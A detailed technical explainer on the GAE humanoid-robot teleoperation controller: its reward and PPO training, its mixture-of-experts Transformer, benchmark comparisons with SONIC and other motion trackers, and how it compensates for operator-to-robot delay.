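GAE's reward does not depend on where the robot is in the room. Zeng and colleagues warn that without such a term, walking forwards and marching on the spot can earn nearly the same reward, and they train their robot to follow the recorded path across the floor. GAE largely avoids this problem because its speed score uses velocity relative to the ground, which is wrong if the robot marches on the spot when it should be walking. But neither the reward nor GAE's input helps the robot correct a drift across the floor. The speed score counts errors in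 vertical speed double, which matters in jumps and squats.

The program subtracts penalties from the four scores for joints near the limits of their range or speed, for high torque, power and acceleration, and for abrupt changes from one command to the next. The penalty for torque limits starts at 75 per cent of what a motor can deliver. Running a motor at 90 per cent loses the robot 0.15 points per step, so the network keeps some strength in reserve unless using it gains more points than it loses.

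### How far ahead the reward reaches

With GAE's discount factor of 0.97, the weights of all future steps add up to:

1 + 0.97 + 0.97² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.97) = 33.3 steps

The weights on future steps fade gradually, falling to one half after 0.46 seconds. Their sum equals that of 33.3 steps at full weight, or 0.67 seconds at 50 steps per second. The first 33 steps carry 63 per cent of the total.

Amadio and Mingo Hoffman use a factor of 0.99, which by the same calculation corresponds to two seconds. A fall two seconds from now that ended all further reward would reduce the total by 37 per cent for their controller, but by only 5 per cent for GAE. A short horizon suits teleoperation in one respect, since nobody knows what the operator will do in two seconds. But it also means that training does little to steer GAE away from movements that cause trouble only later.

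### How PPO improves the network

PPO repeats the same cycle many thousands of times.

First, the simulated robots act for 16 steps, or 0.32 seconds. The network's output for each joint is the centre of a bell curve, and the program draws the actual command at random from that curve. The randomness makes the robots try slightly different commands, some of which turn out better. The program then pauses to learn from the results.

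It then has to judge whether each command was better or worse than usual. The raw reward is a poor guide, because even excellent commands earn little in a difficult jump. A second network, the critic, therefore estimates how much reward the robot can still expect from its present situation. The program compares that estimate V with what happened one step later:

surprise = reward + 0.97 × V(next situation) − V(present situation)

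Suppose the critic expected 60 points, the robot earned 3 in this step, and the critic expects 62 from the new situation. The surprise is 3 + 60.1 − 60 = 3.1, so things went better than expected. To allow for effects that appear later, the program adds the surprises of the following steps, each with 0.873 times the weight of the one before. That number is the discount factor multiplied by a second constant, λ, which is 0.9 in GAE. The total is called the advantage of the command. (Researchers call this calculation generalized advantage estimation and also abbreviate it to GAE, but it has no connection with the controller's name.)

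Finally, the algorithm adjusts the network so that commands with a positive advantage become more probable and commands with a negative advantage less so. PPO's particular feature is a limit on this adjustment. It maximises the average of:

min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage)

The ratio is the command's probability under the adjusted network divided by its probability under the old one, and clipping keeps it between 0.8 and 1.2. If a good command has become 1.5 times as probable, the algorithm counts the ratio as 1.2, so making the command even more probable brings no further gain. This prevents one lucky batch of attempts from undoing what the network has learned.

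This limit probably has almost no effect in GAE. The ratio can move away from 1 only when the algorithm updates the network several times on the same batch, and GAE's published settings specify one update per batch, compared with 20 for Amadio and Mingo Hoffman. GAE keeps its changes small mainly through a learning rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of theirs, and a cap on the size of each update. The algorithm collects new attempts for every small step, which is cautious but takes a lot of computation.

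### A network of 852 million parameters

The generator and the executor have the same design, with about 852 million parameters (adjustable numbers) each. Two small networks first convert the robot's state and the human movement into a common internal format. A Transformer, a type of network best known from language models, then processes the resulting sequence. It learns which earlier moments are relevant to the present one. A third small network turns the Transformer's output into one command per joint.

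The Transformer is a mixture of experts. Parts of it exist in many versions, called experts, and a small component called a router sets how much each expert contributes. Wang, Yang and colleagues write that a jump needs sudden high torque, while standing movements need balance and smoothness, so an adjustment that improves one can worsen the other. Separate experts can ease this problem because they let the two kinds of movement use partly different parameters.

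In many such designs only a few experts work at a time, so the parameter count is a poor guide to the amount of computation. HoloMotion-1.5 has 406 million parameters but uses only 4.2 million of them in each control step, about 1 per cent. Wang and colleagues do not give GAE's number of experts or say how many are active at once. At the usual four bytes per parameter, the executor's full set of parameters would occupy about 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

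Making a controller much larger may improve it only slightly. Wang, Du and colleagues first trained a small general controller and then added 1,024 experts to it. With the experts, the controller completed 13 more of the 2,500 test movements. Wang and colleagues do not compare GAE with a smaller version, so it is unknown how much its size helps.

The router's input can matter more than the number of experts. Chen and colleagues found that a router that used the robot's own state worked much worse on the real robot than in simulation. Small differences between the real robot and the simulation made the router switch between experts, which disrupted the robot's movement. They therefore gave their router only the target movement. The description of GAE does not cover its router's input.

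Two additions help the network to learn. During training, extra outputs predict the future target and the robot's future state, and the algorithm minimises a combined error:

total loss = PPO loss + λₜ × error in predicted target + λₛ × error in predicted state

Here λₜ and λₛ are weights, whose values Wang and colleagues do not report. Prediction errors give the network more detailed feedback than a reward, which only scores how good an attempt was. To predict where a kicking leg will be, the network has to represent how kicks usually continue and how the robot's body responds, and the part that chooses the commands uses the same representation.

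The other addition is to the critic, which has five outputs, or value heads. One estimates future penalties, and the other four estimate future rewards for position, speed, speed of rotation and orientation. A critic with a single output would have to learn a mixture of these quantities, which behave differently. For example, a robot crouching at the limit of its knees may match the target position perfectly while incurring penalties. The program adds the five estimates before it calculates the advantage, so the heads can make the critic more accurate without changing what the policy is rewarded for.

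### The missing cost of training

Wang and colleagues name the simulator, Isaac Lab, and list many of the algorithm's settings, but they do not report how many simulated robots or graphics processors (GPUs) they used or how long training took. Computing time varies widely among other projects. Chen and colleagues trained HoloMotion-1 for about six days on 64 GPUs, or roughly 9,200 GPU-hours. Its successor, HoloMotion-1.5, had about five times as much motion data but a budget of only 83 GPU-hours, because its developers trained the shared part once, trained the experts in small groups, and used a more efficient learning method. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman needed 25 hours on a single GPU for a much smaller network. The two HoloMotion controllers are similar in size and come from the same company, yet their computing time differs a hundredfold, so GAE's 10,000 hours of motion and 852 million parameters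 do not give a usable estimate of the computing time needed to train it.

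## How accurately the robot copies, compared with rival controllers

Most of the evidence on GAE's accuracy comes from a simulated comparison with SONIC, a controller from the American chip maker Nvidia. Wang and colleagues gave both controllers recorded human movements and measured how far the robot strayed from them. GAE completed more of the fast and difficult movements, but the two controllers placed the robot's limbs about equally well.

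### What the scores measure

This comparison used the same three sets of about 50 unseen movements as the one between two-stage and single-stage training. The success rate is the share of movements in which every tracked point on the robot's body stays within 50 centimetres of its target from start to finish.

The 50-centimetre limit is loose for a robot about 1.3 metres tall, since it is 38 per cent of the robot's height. If a low kick should bring the foot 40 centimetres in front of the pelvis, a robot that kept its foot under its pelvis would still pass. The rule is strict in another way, because the whole movement fails if a single body point exceeds the limit, even for an instant. The success rate mainly measures how often the robot avoids falling or losing track of the movement altogether.

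Four averages describe how closely it copies:

- Position error is the distance between a body point and its target, with both measured from the pelvis.
- Rotation error is the angle through which a body part would have to turn to match its target.
- Linear velocity error is the difference between the actual and the intended velocity, including its direction.
- Angular velocity error is the corresponding difference for rotation.

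The velocity errors reveal faults that hardly affect position. If a hand trembles 1 centimetre to either side of its target five times a second, its average position error is only 0.6 centimetres, but its average velocity error is 0.2 metres per second, nearly as large as GAE's average over the whole body.

Measuring error relative to the pelvis hides any drift across the room. *OneSteer* (2026), which presents another controller for Unitree's G1, reports that on the AMASS archive movements SONIC completed, the robot's body parts were off by an average of 3.2 centimetres relative to the pelvis, but the median error in room coordinates was about 10 centimetres. Wang and colleagues give no room-based figure for GAE.

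### The contest with SONIC

Luo and colleagues published SONIC in November 2025. Its first version had 42 million parameters, about a twentieth of GAE's 852 million, and was trained on 700 hours of motion capture for three days on 128 GPUs. Small networks called encoders turn a robot motion, a human motion or a mixture of the two into the same short code. Another network then computes the joint targets from this code and the robot's state.

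In a later version of the paper, the developers say they trained on 611 of the 700 hours, after removing movements the G1 could not perform, such as climbing stairs. *Science Robotics* published the work in 2026, according to *OneSteer*'s reference list. Wang and colleagues cite the 2025 text and do not say which release of SONIC they ran. The choice may matter little, since two releases tested in *OneSteer* had success rates within a percentage point of each other.

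The success rates in the contest were:

| Test set | GAE | SONIC | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (walking, waving) | 97.3% | 95.4% | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Medium (running, kicking, squatting) | 96.9% | 85.2% | 11.7 | 5.6 |
| Hard (jumping, crawling, standing up) | 93.9% | 77.7% | 16.2 | 6.8 |

The last column does not come from Wang and colleagues. It is an estimate of how much the gap would typically vary if they repeated the test with other movements of the same kind. Treating each set as 50 independent trials, the formula is:

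standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/50 + p₂(1 − p₂)/50)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The gap on the easy set is half a standard error, well within chance, and confirming a gap that small would take nearly 800 movements. The gaps on the medium and hard sets are 2.1 and 2.4 standard errors. If the controllers were equally good, a gap of at least two standard errors would still appear in about one test in 20. The average gap across the medium and hard sets is 14 points, with a standard error of 4.4, so chance is unlikely to explain GAE's lead on difficult movements.

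The estimate is rough. Both controllers attempted the same movements, so comparing them movement by movement would be more precise, but Wang and colleagues did not publish that comparison. They also probably ran each movement several times, because one attempt at each of 50 movements could only give rates in steps of 2 per cent. Repeating a movement adds less information than trying a new one.

The errors give a more mixed result. Wang and colleagues print no units, but the values fit metres, seconds and radians, here converted to more familiar units:

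| Average error (GAE / SONIC) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position (cm) | 3.3 / 3.6 | 4.6 / 4.5 | 4.5 / 4.3 |
| Linear velocity (m/s) | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.24 / 0.60 |
| Rotation (degrees) | 15.8 / 12.8 | 15.4 / 15.9 | 19.9 / 21.0 |
| Angular velocity (degrees/s) | 79 / 53 | 62 / 79 | 83 / 85 |

GAE's clearest advantage was in linear velocity, where its error was 40 per cent lower than SONIC's on the medium set and 59 per cent lower on the hard set. On the easy set, GAE's error was 23 per cent higher than SONIC's in rotation and 50 per cent higher in angular velocity. SONIC's position error was also lower, but only by 1 millimetre on the medium set and 2 millimetres on the hard set.

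Oddly, GAE's angular velocity error is larger for walking and waving than for running and kicking. A slight tremble in the limbs could cause this, but Wang and colleagues do not discuss it.

### How fair the contest was

SONIC's 2-millimetre advantage in average position error could arise because its failures leave fewer of the most difficult movements in its average. The averages probably exclude failed attempts or stop at the moment of failure. If they included everything that happened after a failure, and the robot lay on the floor an average of 30 centimetres from its targets in 22 per cent of the hard movements, those movements alone would contribute 6.7 centimetres to SONIC's average error, which is only 4.3 centimetres.

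The target motions may also have favoured one controller. There are several ways to fit a human movement to a robot's body, and the results can differ by centimetres. GAE learned to match robot motions from its own generator, while SONIC learned from motions converted by GMR and another retargeting program. Wang and colleagues do not say which version they used as the target. If they used the generator's, GAE had an advantage in the error scores. The choice affects the success rates much less because the limit is 50 centimetres.

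SONIC may also have had an advantage. It normally receives several future frames of the target movement, which are available in a recording but not in a live performance, while GAE's executor receives none. If SONIC had these frames in the test, GAE's lead is more impressive than it looks, but Wang and colleagues do not describe SONIC's input. They ran GAE without its delay compensation, which slightly reduces accuracy in live use.

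Wang and colleagues also chose the test movements and sorted them by difficulty. If they took the movements from the same sources they used for training, the test resembled GAE's training data more than SONIC's. It is also unclear how new the movements were. Luo and colleagues test new performances of familiar movements separately from types of movement absent from training, but Wang and colleagues guarantee only that the recordings were new. Their results support the company's claim that the robot can carry out unrehearsed movements, but not the stronger claim that it can handle unfamiliar types of movement.

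The comparison also cannot show whether GAE did better because of its size, data or training method, since the two controllers differ in all three.

### How much depends on the test

Several other teams published general motion trackers in 2025 and 2026, and their success rates match or exceed GAE's on some tests. Comparing these rates across papers is misleading because the movements and the rules for success differ. In the study by Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, an attempt failed only if the robot's torso touched the ground, and all their controllers completed every movement. *OneSteer* requires the pelvis to stay within 25 centimetres of its intended height, so a robot that stood upright with its arms hanging could pass a waving test.

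In *HumanTracker*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a larger common test. They recorded 24 professional performers, including dance teachers and fitness coaches, and converted about 153 hours of movement for a robot with 29 joints. They set aside a tenth of this for testing and ran four controllers through the same program. An attempt fails if the height of the pelvis, an ankle or a wrist is off by more than 25 centimetres, or if the pelvis is turned more than 57 degrees from its target.

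One of the four controllers was GMT, a general tracker from 2025 (a different thing from the retargeting program GMR). The others were SONIC, TWIST2 and Humanoid-GPT. The table gives their success rates in per cent, together with those from *OneSteer* for the two controllers that appear in both:

| Test and type of movement | GMT | TWIST2 | SONIC | Humanoid-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: interaction with objects or surroundings | 81.4 | 91.3 | 97.6 | 97.2 |
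| Liu and colleagues: daily movements | 17.0 | 60.1 | 93.8 | 94.4 |
| Liu and colleagues: highly dynamic movements | 36.2 | 39.9 | 82.1 | 86.9 |
| Liu and colleagues: movements on the ground | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.1 | 32.9 |
| *OneSteer*: AMASS | – | – | 98.7 | 95.3 |
| *OneSteer*: BONES-SEED | – | – | 95.5 | 91.0 |

SONIC's success rate ranges from 20 to 99 per cent, depending on the movements. It does poorly on the ground and in highly dynamic movements, which makes its lower scores in GAE's comparison plausible and suggests that Wang and colleagues did not put it at an unfair disadvantage. But their hard set mixes jumps with crawling and standing up, so we can't infer from GAE's 93.9 per cent how it would score on the harder ground movements of *HumanTracker*.

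Longer recordings also give a robot more time to fail. If it has a 1 per cent chance of failing in each second, it completes 86 per cent of 15-second movements but only 72 per cent of 33-second ones. In *HumanTracker*, the highly dynamic recordings average roughly 15 seconds and the daily ones roughly 33, which may partly explain why GMT did worse on daily movements. Wang and colleagues do not give the lengths of their recordings.

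The two tests also rank the leading controllers differently. Humanoid-GPT beat SONIC on three of the four types of movement in *HumanTracker*, while SONIC won both comparisons in *OneSteer*. One of those comparisons used BONES-SEED, a published part of the collection on which Nvidia trained SONIC, so SONIC's training may have included some of the test movements and given it an advantage. The other used AMASS, where Humanoid-GPT scored lower even though it had been trained on that dataset.

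Developers who test their own controller against others usually come out ahead. Luo and colleagues found SONIC better than GMT and two other trackers, and the controller in *OneSteer* had a lower error, measured relative to the pelvis, than every controller it was compared with. Ten of *HumanTracker*'s 14 authors also worked on Humanoid-GPT, which came first overall. This can happen without cheating, because a team knows how to get the best from its own system and naturally tests the abilities it has worked on. GAE's win over SONIC fits this pattern, and neither *HumanTracker* nor *OneSteer* includes GAE.

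Amadio and Mingo Hoffman fixed their 1,024 test movements before running the experiments and retrained TWIST2 on the same data as their own controller, precautions that Wang and colleagues do not report. Even so, neither controller was better on every measure. TWIST2's error in body position was 10 per cent lower than their controller's, but its error in body orientation was 51 per cent higher and its error in joint speed 81 per cent higher. A fair comparison therefore needs to measure several kinds of error and include movements hard enough to cause failures.

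### Errors that people notice

Operators and spectators judge the copying by eye, and average errors only partly predict their judgement. Feet that slide or touch the ground at the wrong moment look wrong but add little to an error averaged over the whole body.

Liu and colleagues measured the mismatch. They showed six doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics pairs of videos in which two controllers performed the same five seconds of movement. The researchers first checked whether either robot had failed or lost its balance, and then compared trembling, foot sliding, the consistency of the walking and naturalness. Liu and colleagues then calculated how often each measure picked the same winner as the researchers:

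| Measure | Agreement with human choice |
|---|---|
| HumanScore | 91% |
| Position error of body points | 84% |
| Joint speed error | 84% |
| Joint angle error | 80% |
| Accuracy of foot contacts | 79% |

HumanScore's first place is unsurprising, because it is a network that Liu and colleagues trained on choices by the same six people. The position error is more relevant to GAE, because Wang and colleagues report a similar measure. The position error agreed with the viewers in about five cases out of six, compared with half for guessing. That is accurate enough to detect a large difference between two controllers, but not to draw conclusions from the 1 or 2 millimetres that separate GAE from SONIC.

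None of GAE's published scores measures foot contact, so a smooth sequence with sliding feet could score nearly the same as one with firm steps.

### Evidence from real robots

High scores in simulation do not guarantee success on a real robot. *OmniXtreme* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for flips, breakdancing and other extreme movements. After its first stage of training, the controller completed 95 per cent of these movements in simulation, but on a real G1 it was unreliable at flips and consistently failed at the acrobatic movements. The team then trained a small correcting network in a simulation with realistic motor limits, stronger disturbances and a penalty for violent braking at the knees. The simulated success rate hardly changed, but the real robot could now perform all of these types of movement.

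On the real robot, 143 of 157 attempts at 24 movements succeeded, or 91 per cent. An attempt counted as a success if nobody had to intervene and no safety mechanism stopped the robot. The success rate ranged from 96 per cent for flips to 80 per cent for acrobatics, though there were only 15 attempts at acrobatics.

Other teams have also published counts. SONIC completed all 50 movements in its first real-robot test. The later version of its paper reports 123 of 124 movements completed, with one attempt at each. The controller in *OneSteer* completed all 27 attempts at nine movements. A perfect score on 27 attempts doesn't rule out occasional failures, because a robot that fails one time in ten would still complete 27 in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

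The robot followed stored movements in all these tests, but Luo and colleagues also measured accuracy with a live operator, who used a VR headset and controllers to make a G1 pick up an apple and put it on a plate. Across 300 recordings, the robot's right wrist was on average 6 centimetres and 8 degrees from its target, and it was more than 13 centimetres off in 5% of recorded moments. These figures measure live copying directly, though only for one wrist during a fairly slow task.

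Wang and colleagues publish no comparable measurement for GAE. They show real robots kicking, kneeling, crawling and standing on one leg under live control, but they don't count attempts or measure errors.

In their most demanding demonstration, two G1 robots running GAE fought each other in a live public show. Each robot copied the unscripted movements of its own operator, who wore motion-capture equipment. The robots swung their arms, turned, stepped and kicked, and according to Wang and colleagues they remained stable throughout.

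The fight is better evidence than the wave and kick in Hangzhou, because it involves many movements in succession and the two operators react to each other with sudden changes of direction that neither can plan. It shows that GAE can keep a robot upright through a stretch of fast, improvised movement outside the laboratory.

One clean fight does not establish how often GAE succeeds. Suppose each robot fell on average once every ten minutes. Both would still get through a three-minute bout without a fall 55 per cent of the time, so robots that fall often could still give a clean performance. Wang and colleagues do not give the length of the fight or the number of shows, and a developer has little reason to publish a bad one. A count of falls per hour over all the shows would be much more informative. A fight is also a poor test of accuracy, because spectators cannot easily compare each robot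 with its operator.

### The claim of a six-month lead

The development team claimed a lead of at least six months over foreign teams in "similar" technology, but CnTechPost does not report what the team meant by "similar". The team could have meant that no foreign team could yet do what Titan o1 did, or that foreign systems did it less well.

Four months before Titan o1's launch, Luo and colleagues at Nvidia had already described SONIC, a system that made a G1 robot copy an operator's whole-body movements in real time. The operator wore a VR headset and two ankle trackers and held a controller in each hand. Like GAE, SONIC needed no separate retargeting program, and it could also copy a person filmed by an ordinary webcam.

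The basic idea is even older. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 conference paper, *Learning Human-to-Humanoid Real-Time Whole-Body Teleoperation*. TWIST, which used live optical motion capture to control a humanoid, appeared in May 2025, ten months before Titan o1.

Chinese competitors help to place GAE in its field, though they don't bear on a claim about foreign teams. On 6 March, 17 days before the launch, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence presented OmniXtreme, according to Beijing Daily's *Capable of Thomas Flares and Dozens of 'Dynamic Movements'* (2026). A single controller performed backflips and martial-arts kicks, which are harder than anything reported from the Hangzhou demonstration, but it followed stored movements rather than a live person. Two of OmniXtreme's developers work at Unitree, which had also shown boxing robots in 2025. Luo and colleagues describe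 such systems as switching between a limited number of boxing clips, which is a different technique from copying an operator's punches as they happen.

The second reading, that GAE was better, is harder to judge. GAE's win over SONIC supports it to some extent, but Wang and colleagues published the results in September 2026, ten months after SONIC appeared. The results show that GAE by then outperformed a controller from the previous year, at least on difficult movements. They do not show how the version presented in March compared with the foreign systems of the time, or how long their developers needed to catch up.

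## Delay, and how the controller compensates for it

In the comparison with SONIC, GAE followed recorded movements with its delay compensation switched off. With a live operator, sensors must first measure each movement and a network must carry the data to the controller, so the robot always works from slightly old information. The time between the operator's movement and the robot's matching movement is the end-to-end delay. If the operator's hand moves at 2 metres per second and the delay is 100 milliseconds, the robot copies a position 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 metres behind the hand's current one. This gap is more than four times GAE's average position error on the hardest simulated movements.

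Xiong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *ExtremControl*, tested how much delay an operator can tolerate. Their own system for the Unitree G1 has a delay of about 50 milliseconds, and they lengthened it by holding the motion data in a queue. At each setting the operator made ten attempts at three tasks:

| Total delay | Ping-pong balls returned | Time a ball stayed balanced on the bat | Time to stack cubes |
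|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 80% | 7.3 s | 7.6 s |
| 100 ms | 60% | 3.6 s | 8.3 s |
| 150 ms | 30% | 1.3 s | 9.5 s |
| 200 ms | 20% | 1.5 s | 10.1 s |

A person needs roughly 200 milliseconds to react to something unexpected, so a delay of the same length doubles the response time, which ruins the ball games. Stacking cubes takes only a third longer, because the cubes stay still and the operator can move, wait and correct. In *HuMiT*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that operators of slower systems paused after each motion to correct it.

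### Where the time goes

Wang and colleagues name five sources of delay: sensing, communication, preprocessing, the network's computation and the response of the motors. They do not say how long each takes in GAE. Xiong and colleagues publish such a breakdown for their system:

| Stage | Optical motion capture | VR equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing (average age of the latest measurement) | 4 ms | 8 ms |
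| Wireless transmission | none | 8 ms |
| Transfer between computers | 0.4 ms | 0.4 ms |
| Preprocessing (fitting the movement to the robot) | 0.3 ms | 0.3 ms |
| Network computation | 0.06 ms | 0.06 ms |
| Sending commands to the robot | under 1 ms | under 1 ms |
| Motor response, including the wait for the next control step | 46 ms | 46 ms |
| Sum | 51 ms | 63 ms |
| Measured from operator to robot | 54 ms | 64 ms |

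The sensing delay arises because the cameras deliver 120 postures per second, one every 8.3 milliseconds, so the latest one is on average about 4 milliseconds old when the controller reads it. The controller adds its own delay because it runs at 50 steps per second, so a new measurement waits 10 milliseconds on average, and up to 20, before it can influence a command.

Preprocessing and computation take almost no time here, but they can account for most of the delay in other systems. In TWIST, Ze and colleagues attributed 0.7 seconds to producing the robot's target motion and 0.2 seconds to the network. GAE avoids the first delay because it needs no retargeting during operation. Its computing time is harder to estimate. SONIC's network takes 1 to 2 milliseconds per step on the robot's onboard computer, according to Luo and colleagues, and GAE's network is about 20 times as large. If GAE used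 all its parameters at every step, the processor would have to read 3.4 gigabytes every 20 milliseconds, so computation could be a noticeable part of the delay.

The motors respond slowly because of the formula that drives them. Its damping term, D × speed, resists all movement of the joint, including the intended movement. A joint turning at a steady speed therefore trails its target by just enough for the spring term to balance the damping:

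P × (target angle − actual angle) = D × speed

Dividing the angle by the speed gives the time by which the joint trails:

lag = D / P

With the constants that Xiong and colleagues use, this lag is 0.2 seconds. A trained policy can shorten it by setting each target further along the movement, but this requires information about the upcoming movement. In simulation, policies that received the next 0.64 seconds of the movement reduced the lag to about 20 milliseconds. Policies without future frames kept a longer lag, which Xiong and colleagues shortened by about 70 milliseconds by changing the formula so that the damper no longer resists most of the intended speed.

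SONIC follows the operator's movement about 200 milliseconds late, so that the ten future frames it uses have already arrived when it needs them. Cao and colleagues measured an end-to-end delay of 245 milliseconds for SONIC in this form. With four future frames instead of ten, the delay fell to 145 milliseconds, but the success rate on AMASS movements in simulation also fell, from 80 to 60 per cent. GAE's executor relies on prediction. It uses no future frames and, as far as Wang and colleagues describe it, no changed motor formula.

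### Aiming at the present

The whole recording is available during training, so the program can withhold the latest part from the executor and still use it for scoring. For each simulated robot, the program picks a random delay τ, counted in control steps of 20 milliseconds. At time t, the executor receives the robot's current state, the human motion only up to time t − τ, and the value of τ. The program rewards the robot for matching the trajectory that the generator produced for time t, so copying the delayed motion exactly would receive a lower reward than matching the operator's current movement.

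Suppose τ is 4, a delay of 0.08 seconds, and the latest data put a punching hand 30 centimetres in front of the shoulder, moving forwards at 2 metres per second. At constant speed, the hand would have moved another 16 centimetres by now, putting it 46 centimetres in front. But an arm near full stretch has to slow down, and a boxer soon pulls the fist back. A fixed rule that multiplied speed by time would miss this, but the executor can learn how punches usually continue from many recorded examples. When a movement could continue in several ways, a compromise between them often earns the best average reward.

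The executor receives τ through how its Transformer represents time. A Transformer works on a sequence of tokens, each of which is here a list of numbers describing the operator's motion or the robot's state at one moment. To determine how much one token should draw on another, it derives a list called the query from the first and a list called the key from the second, multiplies them number by number and adds up the products. This sum does not depend on the order of the tokens, so on its own it would treat a raised foot the same whether the foot was raised just now or a second ago.

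Rotary position embeddings (RoPE), a technique from language models, supply the missing order. The program treats the numbers in each list as pairs and each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. It then turns every arrow by an angle proportional to the token's index, which is its place in time. For a query arrow of length |q| with index m and a key arrow of length |k| with index n, the contribution to the sum becomes:

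|q| × |k| × cos(φ + (m − n) × α)

Here φ is the angle between the arrows before turning, and α is the turn per step. The indices appear only as their difference, m − n, so the sum depends on how far apart in time the two tokens are.

If a robot token and a human token both have index 100, they have turned equally far, and the turns cancel out. If the human token has index 96 instead and α is 10 degrees, a difference of 40 degrees remains. The network learns in training that this difference means the human motion is four steps older than the robot's state. Real tokens contain many pairs that turn at different rates, which lets the network tell short intervals from long ones.

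GAE uses this property to represent the delay. Wang and colleagues shift the indices of the human-motion tokens according to τ and leave the robot's tokens where they are. Shifting both would have no effect, since only the difference counts. The postures and speeds in the input stay the same, and so do the network's parameters, but the network now relates the same motion to a later target. (Wang and colleagues do not give the direction of the shift. Moving the index back, as in the example, is the natural choice because it gives the time at which the sensors recorded the motion.)

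Training covers many values of τ, so one network works for all of them. Operators can measure their equipment's delay, set τ to match, and change it later without retraining. Because τ is a whole number of control steps, a true delay of 70 milliseconds falls between τ = 3 (60 milliseconds) and τ = 4 (80 milliseconds). Either choice is off by 10 milliseconds, or 2 centimetres for a hand moving at 2 metres per second.

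### What looking ahead costs

Predicting further ahead makes the copy less accurate. Wang and colleagues ran the same network on the hard test set, which contains jumping, crawling and standing up, and changed only τ. The errors, converted to familiar units, were:

| Horizon | Success | Position error | Linear velocity error | Rotation error | Angular velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0 (0 ms) | 93.9% | 4.5 cm | 0.24 m/s | 19.9° | 83°/s |
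| τ = 1 (20 ms) | 93.7% | 4.6 cm | 0.25 m/s | 20.3° | 87°/s |
| τ = 2 (40 ms) | 94.0% | 4.8 cm | 0.27 m/s | 20.9° | 92°/s |
| τ = 3 (60 ms) | 93.8% | 5.0 cm | 0.29 m/s | 21.5° | 97°/s |
| τ = 4 (80 ms) | 92.8% | 5.3 cm | 0.31 m/s | 22.3° | 101°/s |
| τ = 5 (100 ms) | 92.1% | 5.6 cm | 0.33 m/s | 23.1° | 105°/s |

The success rate falls by 1.8 percentage points from the first row to the last. With about 50 movements in the set, that is less than one additional failure and could easily be chance. The errors rise from each row to the next, so their increase is unlikely to be chance. At 100 milliseconds, the position error is 24 per cent higher than without anticipation, and the linear velocity error is 35 per cent higher. The velocity error grows more because velocity can change within a few steps, while position changes only as velocity accumulates.

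Looking 100 milliseconds ahead adds 1.1 centimetres to the average position error. A hand moving at 0.5 metres per second relative to the pelvis travels 5 centimetres in that time, so for most lively movements the prediction should remove far more error than it adds. This assumes that Wang and colleagues measured the errors against the target τ steps ahead. They do not say so, but if they had measured against the older posture, a robot running 100 milliseconds ahead would have had much larger errors during jumps.

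The test did not include a version of GAE that copies motion from 100 milliseconds ago, and nobody has published how such a version scores against the operator's present movement. That comparison would directly show the benefit of compensating for the delay. The simulated delay also matched τ exactly, whereas the two can differ on a real robot.

### Two robots side by side

Wang and colleagues also tested anticipation on hardware. Two G1 robots copied the same operator at the same time, one with τ = 0 and the other with τ = 4, an anticipation horizon of 80 milliseconds. In the published pictures, the robot with τ = 0 is still in an earlier posture when the operator has reached the next one, while the robot with τ = 4 stays closer to the operator throughout the sequence.

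The two robots are the same model and copy the same movement, so the visible difference between them probably comes from τ, but the test does not establish how large that difference is. Wang and colleagues do not report either robot's lag in milliseconds or the number of repetitions, and they chose which sequence to print. A video of the same scene would have been enough to measure both lags.

### Movements that give no warning

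Prediction works when the operator's recent movement indicates what they will do in the next tenth of a second. A swinging arm cannot reverse instantly, and a walker's next step resembles the last one. A movement that begins without warning cannot be predicted this way. Suppose an operator who is standing still throws a punch, accelerating the hand at 20 metres per second squared. With a delay of 80 milliseconds, the hand has already travelled ½ × 20 × 0.08² = 0.064 metres, or about 6 centimetres, and reached 1.6 metres per second before the first sign of the punch reaches the executor. No setting of τ can recover that time, so the robot starts late and has to move faster than the operator to catch up.

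Sudden stops cause the opposite error. If a hand moving at 2 metres per second brakes at the same rate, it stops after 10 centimetres. A prediction made 100 milliseconds earlier, just as braking starts, would have it travel 20 centimetres. A robot that predicts may therefore push into an object that a lagging robot would only reach late. For careful work close to objects or people, a smaller τ may be safer.

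Some movements that look sudden begin with preparation that the suit records. Before kicking, for example, a standing person shifts their weight onto the other leg. But the same preparation can precede different movements. Xiong and colleagues write that a remaining source of delay in the legs is the controller's need to distinguish starting to walk from just lifting a foot.

The executor also cannot predict a reaction to something that has only just happened. When somebody throws a ball at the robot, nothing in the operator's earlier movement shows where the catching hand will go. Cao and colleagues tested this with a G1. Their system, which has a delay of 65 milliseconds, caught 2 of 10 balls, while TWIST2 and the faster version of SONIC caught none. This is consistent with real delay mattering here, but the evidence is weak, because a system that caught one ball in five would still miss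 ten in a row about 11 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues attribute their own system's misses to the difference in reach between the operator's and the robot's arms rather than to delay.

### From Beijing to Hangzhou

In the hardest test of GAE's timing, an operator in Beijing controlled a humanoid in Hangzhou, about 1,300 kilometres away, with anticipation switched on. According to Wang and colleagues, the robot remained stable throughout as it closely followed the operator's arm waving, stepping and boxing, and used its dexterous hands to grasp a bottle and handle a cardboard box.

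Distance itself accounts for little of the delay. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the minimum travel time is:

1,300 km / 200,000 km/s = 0.0065 s = 6.5 ms

That is a third of one control step. The actual time is longer because data rarely take the direct route. Network operators hand traffic to each other at exchange points that may be far from the straight line, and every router on the way adds time by receiving, queuing and forwarding the data.

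Queues also vary in length, which makes the delay vary. This variation, called jitter, is harder to deal with than a long but constant delay. Suppose most data arrive after 30 milliseconds and some after 70. If the engineers set τ for the usual case, a hand moving at 2 metres per second is 8 centimetres out of place whenever the data are late. They can instead hold the early data until they are 70 milliseconds old, which makes the delay constant but longer. The network then has to predict further ahead, which made it less accurate in the simulations. Wang and colleagues do not describe how they handled jitter.

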